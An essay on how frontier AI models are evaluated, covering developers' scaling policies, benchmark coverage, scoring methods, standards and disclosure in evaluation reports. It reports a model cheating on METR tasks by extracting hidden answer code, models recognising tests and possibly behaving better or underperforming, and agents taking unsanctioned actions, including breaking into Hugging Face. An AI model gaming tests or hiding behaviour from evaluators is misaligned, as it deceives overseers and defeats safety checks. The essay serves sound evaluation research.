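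The decision is a fairly clear case of an evaluation stopping a release, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had said doesn't always happen. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't judge how close it came because the press accounts give neither the bar nor the model's score. A later model could pass because it behaves better or because OpenAI has lowered the bar, and the public might not be able to tell which.

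### Anthropic's thresholds and the pause it no longer promises

Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a capability threshold, the company would need stricter safeguards, and the policy implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't provide them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated such safeguards, called ASL-3, which mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

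Anthropic (2026) admits that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't strongly support the conclusion that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. In such cases, Anthropic added the safeguards anyway.

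Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates "non-novel" from "novel" chemical and biological weapons, as GovAI describes. Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections at these thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The division probably makes some of the testing easier, since experts know the steps for making existing weapons and can test a model on them. The novel category will be much harder to rule out, because experts can't write a complete test for a weapon that nobody has invented.

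The new version also drops the language that implied a pause. Anthropic's reasons include the ambiguity of the tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of building the strongest safeguards alone. The company also argues that if it stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and less responsible developers might take the lead. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Another justification, which GovAI mentions, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

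Critics saw Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. thezvi's list of abandoned commitments, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, includes one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter there replied that Anthropic's employees had called the old policy an explicit commitment and had invited people to hold the company to it. Karnofsky asked readers to judge the changes on their merits. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that people shouldn't be afraid to admit a mistake.

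GovAI's reviewers started out fairly negative and became more positive. They point out that the promise in the old policy was always conditional, because a footnote contained an escape clause, though Anthropic did little to correct people who thought it was unconditional. They also doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract as much attention as a pause.

Anthropic's main arguments for dropping the pause are ambiguity and competition, and ambiguity is the weaker one. A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a line can treat it as though it had, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. The argument from competition doesn't depend on the quality of the tests, because a company that believes stopping alone would make the world less safe wouldn't stop even if the tests were perfect. Competition therefore seems to explain the change better than the state of evaluation science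 does, and better tests alone probably wouldn't bring the pause back.

Anthropic also removed a threshold for automated AI research. Under that threshold, if a model could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The threshold that remains applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. A model might replace many junior researchers without reaching the remaining threshold.

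Under Anthropic's old policy, a bad evaluation result could in principle stop development. Now it mostly feeds into Risk Reports, where the company can tell the public that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to a rival's high-risk release, if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. In August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that date largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold once models get near it, but that is also when a company has the strongest commercial reason to loosen it.

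### Whether popular benchmarks serve the purpose in the law

When a law fixes the purpose of an evaluation, companies still need tests that serve that purpose. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether popular benchmarks do this, using 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the EU's Code of Practice treats as relevant to systemic risk.

The researchers read public documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six contain 194,955 questions, too many to label by hand, so human experts labelled a sample of 597 and the researchers compared three language models' labels with theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities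 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers then used it to label all the questions, allowing more than one label per question.

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to present false information as fact (hallucination), and 31.2 per cent tested for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research.

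Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the Code's four compulsory risks. The last column below separates out the questions that directly test the central ability.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
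| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber ability |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

The 88.2 per cent figure for manipulation is far too high. It includes questions on hallucination and social bias, and the study treats a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question as a hallucination. The total also adds up labels, so a question with two labels can count twice. Only about 0.3 per cent of the questions concern manipulation directly. The figure for loss of control has a similar problem. Of its 844 questions, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

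The study is weaker evidence about what developers test. Prandi and colleagues' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's tests, but the six benchmarks don't include them. The researchers also excluded coding benchmarks and acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR. A sample of mostly general-knowledge and reasoning questions was likely to contain little about weapons or hacking. Some of the gaps have narrowed since 2025. ExploitBench tests offensive cyber ability directly, although Astra's perfect score means it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

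Even with these limits, the numbers show that a developer couldn't meet a duty to assess systemic risk by reporting its scores on these six benchmarks. Of the nearly 200,000 questions in them, only 17 test what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

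## Which method is used, and who sets it

Even a test that suits its purpose can give very different results depending on how the evaluator runs and scores it, as two well-known tests showed in 2026.

### One model, several scores

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to calculate the time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent.

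GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
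|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model finishes a task within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with long programming jobs that it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

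A developer that must strengthen its safeguards at 40 hours, like the one in the earlier example, could carry on as before under METR's usual method but would have to strengthen them under either of the others. Even a fixed scoring rule wouldn't fully determine the result. METR believes the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and an evaluator that misses a cheat will count it as a success.

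METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This was a sensible way to deal with a failed measurement, but OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied those other scores.

The other test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores better if it needs fewer actions. In September ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

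The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own products. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with the reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result with the Standard harness.

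OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At that time the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is fair, since people who use its products get a model that remembers what it was doing.

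ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because a shared, minimal interface allows an equal comparison between companies. It now publishes both scores with labels. The Standard score is better for a ranking, but an evaluator making a decision about danger should use whichever set-up brings out the most ability, because a criminal would do the same.

Problems arise when people mix the two. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9 per cent score in its opening paragraph. Many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the error and admits that TNW's own coverage had made it. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a huge improvement on 7.8.

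### What a method has to settle

An evaluator who wants to repeat someone else's test needs to know at least eight things about it.

| Element | What has to be decided | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks to use, and whether developers can see them beforehand | A model may have learned public questions during training |
| Elicitation | Prompts, settings and any extra training | Poor prompts make a model look less capable |
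| Tools | Whether the model can run code, search the internet or keep notes | A model with internet access may look up the answers |
| Computing budget | How long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets | With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum |
| Number of runs | How often to repeat each task | One run can't separate luck from ability |
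| Scoring | What counts as success, and how to treat cheating and refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| Human baseline | Which people the model has to match, and under what conditions | A baseline of experts is much harder to beat than one of novices |
| Pass mark | Which result makes somebody act | The same score can allow a release or block it |

To set its human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and didn't select them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which is harder to beat than a baseline that includes those who got stuck. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

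ARC Prize also states that humans can solve every one of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public set. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable even if many people fail at it. A model that scores 60 per cent is therefore far below humans when compared with ARC Prize's claim, but well above the average tester when compared with OpenAI's estimate.

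The number of runs matters most for models that will work unsupervised. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 leading models in which researchers ran each task five times to separate models that always fail at the same tasks from models that fail unpredictably. Suppose two models each complete 70 of 100 tasks in a single run, but the first always succeeds at the same 70 tasks while the second has a 70 per cent chance at every task. Over five runs, the first would succeed every time at 70 tasks and the second at only about 17, because 0.7^5 is roughly 0.17.

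A company can avoid giving the predictable model the 30 tasks it can't do, but it can't do the same with the erratic one. The Princeton researchers found that models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became much more accurate but only marginally more reliable. They therefore want evaluators to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They also recommend testing whether the model still succeeds when the instructions are reworded or when evaluators introduce faults such as a failed connection.

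NIST has published a statistical method that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. A model that gets 80 of 100 chemistry questions right is 80 per cent accurate on those questions, but an official who wants to know how it would do on other chemistry questions has to allow for the chance that this set was unusually easy.

### Four qualities of a sound method

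In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed that any method should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU's Code of Practice later required the first three for full evaluations, but not portability.

Internal validity, or accuracy within the test itself, can depend on wording, because rephrasing a benchmark question can substantially change a model's score. Even with identical phrasing, one researcher got noisy results when she ran the same science benchmark ten times. Paskov and colleagues suggest rules on statistical power and question order, among other things.

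Results can also lack external validity, meaning that they don't hold outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but the test didn't account for how cheaply people can remove the safeguards by retraining the model. The result may have been accurate for the model as Meta supplied it, but it showed little about what a determined criminal could do with the model.

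A test is reproducible only if evaluators record details that seem trivial, such as the hardware, the software versions and the random seed (a number that fixes the computer's "random" choices). Paskov and colleagues accept that some evaluations can't be reproducible but want evaluators to justify this. Testing by an expert red team that changes tactics as it learns is probably the best example of such an evaluation.

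A test is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without rebuilding it. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software helps with this because evaluators can use it to run the same test on different models. Portability matters in the EU because the AI Office or the experts it appoints may want to run a developer's own test. If that test works only with the developer's internal software, they need either the developer's help or months of engineering.

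These four qualities can conflict, so no single method can maximise them all, and which to prioritise again depends on the decision at stake. ARC Prize's Standard harness is easy to use with any company's model, but it lacks the memory that real products have, so it gives up some external validity for comparability. Publishing all the test questions makes a result easier to reproduce, but the next generation of models may train on them, so Paskov and colleagues suggest releasing data and code securely.

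Paskov and colleagues also warn that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field. They propose a taskforce of vetted independent researchers, within the bodies that the AI Act creates, to keep the standards up to date. The signatories on the Code's own taskforce know a lot about testing, but they have to pay for whatever the taskforce decides is necessary.

### Guidance for people who run tests

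Government agencies often publish voluntary guidelines, which people loosely call standards. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes these from standards in the strict sense, which are documents "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". An agency can write a guideline alone and revise it quickly. A standard takes longer, but companies can cite it in contracts and certifiers can check compliance with it.

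The most detailed international guideline is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It gives third-party evaluators step-by-step advice on using existing tests that software can grade. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the EU.

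Its clearest instruction concerns elicitation. Evaluators improve their prompts by trial and error, and if they do this on the same questions that they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets:

- two to five questions for early experiments
- typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for improving the prompts and settings
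- typically 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, which evaluators shouldn't look at until they have finished tuning

The split makes the final score less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and an evaluator saves 50 for the final score. If the model gets 80 per cent of those right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with under 6 for the full 200. With a small benchmark, an evaluator may have to choose between a slightly inflated score and an imprecise one. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of questions matters more.

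The guideline also offers a good answer to the dispute over harnesses. It separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. Grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the evaluator wants to measure the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another.

Evaluators often use a language model to grade open-ended answers. The Network wants them to check a representative sample of the model's grading against human judgements. It also wants them to keep full logs, record every setting, report the uncertainty and run each question several times. It doesn't say how many times, and it sets no pass mark.

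The guideline leaves out most of the methods that matter for severe risks, including red-teaming, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and expert assessment, and it only partly applies to tests of agents. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. A developer could follow every recommendation and still not know whether its model is safe to release. Automated tests are a reasonable place to start because they are the cheapest and best understood, but the title "best practice" could suggest that the guideline covers more than it does. The members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

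Governments have interests in such work beyond good science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American member, CAISI, takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". So far this aim seems to have had little effect on the technical advice, since recommendations such as keeping test questions separate from tuning questions are not specifically American.

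The Network built on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released in January 2026 for comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary advice for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluators. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

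Under NIST's draft best practices, as Smith (2026) summarises them in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should record whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only something related to it. They should also think carefully before giving a model internet access and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft lists design principles, such as comparability and external validity, and leaves evaluators to balance them. It treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which the Princeton researchers wanted to change.

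NIST's CAISI gives more specific advice on cheating. It encourages evaluators to search the full transcripts of a test with AI tools, because spot checks may miss rare cases, and to describe how they reviewed the transcripts when they publish results. Without that description, readers can't tell whether a long time horizon reflects skill or undetected cheating, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

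### The slow route to a formal standard

NIST is also preparing a proposal for a formal standard on testing AI. It calls the proposal a "zero draft", a text it hands over to the private organisations that write standards. The draft would first go to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. If SC 42 takes it up, other countries' delegates can change it, and NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor.

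NIST's 2025 outline of its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* deliberately avoids prescribing methods, because NIST considers the field too fast-moving for a specific technical standard. NIST wants to give organisations a common vocabulary and a procedure for choosing their own tests.

NIST treats testing as a kind of evaluation that measures defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. An improvised red-team exercise would probably be an evaluation but not a test. If lawmakers adopted this distinction, they could require a repeatable procedure by writing "testing" rather than "evaluation" into a law.

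The Frontier Model Forum wants the standard to include separate guidance for general-purpose AI. It gave NIST the example of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which has one kind of input and a few possible outputs, so experts know what can go wrong and can test for it. But nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, so the Forum asked for an appendix that draws on its own technical reports on how its members test their models.

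The request makes sense technically, because few others have as much experience with these tests. Granting it would also turn the industry's current habits into an international reference point. The Forum's advice on "marginal risk" shows why outsiders should examine such proposals closely. It recommends that evaluators often measure how much danger a model adds compared with other available applications and resources. This avoids counting facts that any library would supply as a danger of the model. But if the comparison includes rival models, every company can truthfully report that its model adds little, even while the combined danger keeps growing.

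Progress has been slow: comments on the outline closed in September 2025, and at the end of July 2026 NIST still listed only the outline, although its companion draft on documentation had reached a full public version. In August NIST published another flexible framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out four stages for building a customised assessment from an organisation's own objectives. A hospital and a bank could both follow it correctly and end up with completely different tests.

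NIST sets the method when it runs the test itself. In July 2026 it launched a voluntary programme in which developers submit models for testing on unseen data, with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). The programme begins with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so it doesn't yet help anyone who needs to test for hacking or biological risks.

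Existing ISO/IEC standards don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for what, so a company can be certified under it without having tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The 29119 series covers software testing in general, and SC 42 has been working on a series about testing AI systems, numbered 42119.

Europe has a stronger reason to write a detailed standard, because Article 55 of the Act refers to "standardised protocols". Developers can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request. Complying with a harmonised standard would give a developer a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not. But the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have concentrated on the Act's high-risk systems, such as software that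 screens job applicants. There appears to be no harmonised standard yet for evaluating general-purpose models, so the Code remains the closest thing to an official method.

El Filali and Bedar see the same restraint in the EU and the United States. The drawback is that each company has to define a proper evaluation for itself while experts still disagree on what counts as one.

### China's question counts and pass rates

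China's rules for public chatbots are much more specific. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services, and a national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. English translations of the 2024 document give these minimum figures for testing a model's answers:

| Test | Size of the question bank | Questions in the test | Pass mark |
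|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 2025 standard follows the same general approach, although individual figures may differ. It is formally a recommendation, but providers can hardly ignore it because they have to submit a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

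With a rule this precise, a company knows when it has finished, and an official can check the result without being an expert. A sample of 1,000 questions is also large enough to give fairly consistent decisions. A chatbot that answers 92 per cent of such questions acceptably will pass about 99 per cent of the time, while one that answers only 88 per cent acceptably will pass about 3 per cent of the time. Using both refusal tests prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

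The numbers are less precise than they look, though. The provider can build the question bank itself, within required categories, and easy questions would raise the pass rate. The pass rate also depends on someone's judgment of which answers are acceptable. In China this includes whether they conform to the state's political values, so a government that disagreed with those values couldn't use the result.

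A fixed pass rate also suits severe risks poorly. The content test allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which might be tolerable for rude remarks but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. As with Astra's refusals, a 95 per cent rate won't stop someone who keeps trying. The standard mainly checks what a chatbot will say, so it doesn't measure what the underlying model could do with its refusals removed.

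Companies also have an incentive to train their models for a known target. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that a NIST draft warns about this and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. China reduces the problem somewhat by telling providers to keep updating their questions, but providers still know what kind of question to expect.

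Western regulators could copy the form of these rules without their content. They could set a minimum number of runs, require a random sample of questions and demand a test in both directions, while leaving the choice of tasks to experts who revise it regularly.

### Models that recognise a test

The more closely evaluators follow a published method, the more easily a model may recognise the test, because test formats and questions end up on the internet and developers train new models on internet text. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do worse.

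A model's ability to recognise tests can seriously distort a propensity evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator will see it misbehave in 2 per cent of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

The Network asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised it is being tested and to discuss how this affects the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by varying the tasks or copying them from real use. But if every evaluator varies the tasks differently, their results are harder to compare, and making results comparable is much of the purpose of a standard.

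METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment while working on its tasks. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it thought that if OpenAI can catch something so obvious, it would probably also notice more worrying tendencies, such as seeking power. METR would be more concerned if the next model hardly misbehaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

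A good test result is very hard to interpret, because a trustworthy model and one that has learned to hide its behaviour would get the same score. METR argues that a traditional test before release can't tell them apart, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. With that access, an outside evaluator could check whether the model also behaves well during ordinary work, when it has less reason to suspect a test.

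### Tests that cause harm

Until recently, a badly designed evaluation mostly wasted time or misled its readers, but in 2026 it could also harm people who had nothing to do with it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of unsanctioned action while running tests.

In these incidents, as in the cheating that METR found, a model uses a weakness in its surroundings that the evaluator didn't know about. The model may reach a file with the answers, which makes its score false, or the open internet, which may put a stranger's computer at risk. The danger is greatest in the tests that matter most for security, because evaluators remove the safeguards and encourage the model to attack.

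The Network recommends switching off internet access unless the test needs it and carefully isolating the test environment. It presents these steps mainly as ways to stop models from finding the answers, but they also protect outsiders. OpenAI's wider monitoring and faster shutdowns should limit the damage if isolation fails. Simulated targets also protect outsiders, because a model that attacked a honeypot in the retest of Astra would have hit only OpenAI's own decoy.

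But containment makes tests less realistic. Evaluators can't see what a model would do with internet access if it has none, and a crude imitation of the internet may reveal to the model that it is being tested. According to PYMNTS, the Hugging Face incident strengthened calls for test environments that resemble the real world more closely but give models fewer opportunities to manipulate the evaluation. Evaluators can partly achieve both by building detailed simulations, but these cost far more than an ordinary benchmark.

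A method for testing agents should therefore specify containment as well as the eight elements above. This includes which networks the model can reach, who watches the test, and who has the authority to stop it. Evaluators also need to agree with the developer beforehand on who informs the victim and pays for the damage if something escapes. Without such an agreement, a small nonprofit might reasonably refuse to run the most dangerous tests, because it probably could not afford to compensate a large company.

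## What evaluation reports disclose

When a law doesn't fix who tests a model, when, for what purpose or how, the developer and the evaluator decide these points themselves, and outsiders find out only if somebody publishes them. If a law guaranteed outside evaluators 20 working days, readers could assume that a test had lasted at least that long, even if the report didn't give its length. Without such a law, readers of the same report would have to guess whether the evaluators had two days or two months.

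Staufer and colleagues designed the "audit card", a checklist of facts about an evaluation, to prevent this kind of omission. Evaluators can publish it separately or include it in an existing document, such as a system card, the safety document that many developers release with a new model. It has three general principles (the first three rows below) and six specific features. The last column shows how thoroughly 20 published reports covered each one.

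| Part of the card | What evaluators should disclose | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Why they chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What they took for granted, for example about how attackers behave | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the test can't show | 1.30 |
| Auditor identity | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | The version tested, the aim, the type of evaluation and when the findings lapse | 1.25 |
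| Method | The set-up, how it relates to the risk, and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, plus time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were selected and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

### What the 20 reports left out

The reports date from October 2023 to February 2025. Staufer and colleagues scored each one 2 for comprehensive information on a point, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. No report scored 2 for access or for integrity, and none stated when its findings would expire. Seven disclosed something about access or resources. Three disclosed something about integrity, but the details tended to concern the people who supplied human baselines rather than the auditors.

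Outside evaluators did no better on integrity. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and all seven scored 0 for it. These reports were somewhat more thorough overall, averaging about 0.98 across all nine parts of the card, compared with 0.80 for the developers' 13 reports. The integrity scores are odd because independence is an outside evaluator's main advantage over the developer's own staff, and readers can't judge it without knowing who chose and paid the evaluator. An evaluation specialist at an AI company suggested that gaps of this kind arise because evaluators lack time or believe that the technical details are enough to show a test's quality.

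The scores measure how thoroughly evaluators reported, which may have little to do with how well they tested. A report would get full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The survey predates every current frontier model. Average scores for four Google DeepMind documents varied widely, from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that thoroughness depended more on the team or the occasion than on a company rule.

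### STREAM and the reports of 2025

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard for one kind of test, benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

STREAM goes further than the audit card on purpose and method. Under STREAM, a report should state which results would rule a danger in or out, show a sample question, and disclose which safeguards were active and how many times the developer ran the test. It should also say what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusions and whether the developer had registered those conditions in advance. Developers should disclose how long they had to interpret the results before deployment and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation. Its 28 criteria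 don't cover who ran the evaluation or who paid for it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three developers' reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The selected reports were among the most detailed available, so those from the rest of the industry were probably worse. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. None of the three included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion.

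An omission in OpenAI's report on o3 hid an increase in ability. The report gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the same score of 59 per cent on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. SecureBio hadn't yet published this advice when OpenAI released its report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models.

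Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model did better than the experts on three of six tests and about as well on the other three. The added scores considerably change the impression of the model's ability, but the comparison gives the model an advantage on the virology test because the experts took the harder version.

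Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) supports this for some leading models. It describes GPT-5's documentation as having extensive safety sections, including red-teaming by several outside organisations. But across 100 model cards, it found that technical categories were present in more than 90 per cent, while safety-critical ones were often present in fewer than half. These figures record only whether a topic appears, so a single vague sentence could count. No one appears to have repeated Staufer and colleagues' survey for the system cards of 2026.

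### Short cards and a shared database

Two further schemes have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form that a developer fills in when it releases a model. The form lists the languages and types of input tested, the ability or risk each benchmark measures, the metric, and the scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. It is meant to appear wherever people download or use the model. Its brevity is an advantage because a customer might read one page but probably won't read a long system card.

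The sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, shows how little a short form can disclose. It gives one safety result, 80.6, and lists the metric as "N.A". According to a footnote, the score combines six datasets. A reader can't tell from the card what the score measures or whether it is a percentage. The form also has no place for the margin of error or for any outside evaluator's role.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public website, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that automatically gathers existing results. The site shows whether a reader could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It gives researchers the detailed settings and officials a plain-language summary. Anka Reuel also co-wrote the audit card paper.

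The database covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The settings most often missing were the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported results, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of them.

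These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. The website gets its data from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting that a developer mentions in a PDF may be missing from it. The database also covers benchmarks in general, most of which have little to do with severe risks. The figures are better evidence that test conditions are hard to find and compare than that developers never published them.

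The four schemes cover the questions that rules leave open quite differently:

| | Who | When | For what | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit card | Expertise, selection and pay | Time available, repeat tests and expiry | Aim and risk scenario | General account |
| STREAM | Only human graders and comparison groups | Time to interpret results before deployment | Risk scenario and decisive results | Detailed account |
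| EvalCards | No field; the developer writes the card | At release and after major changes | Ability or risk behind each benchmark | Metric and style of prompt |
| Evaluation Cards | Developer or outsider | Whether the model or benchmark is still maintained | What each benchmark measures | Settings needed to rerun the test |

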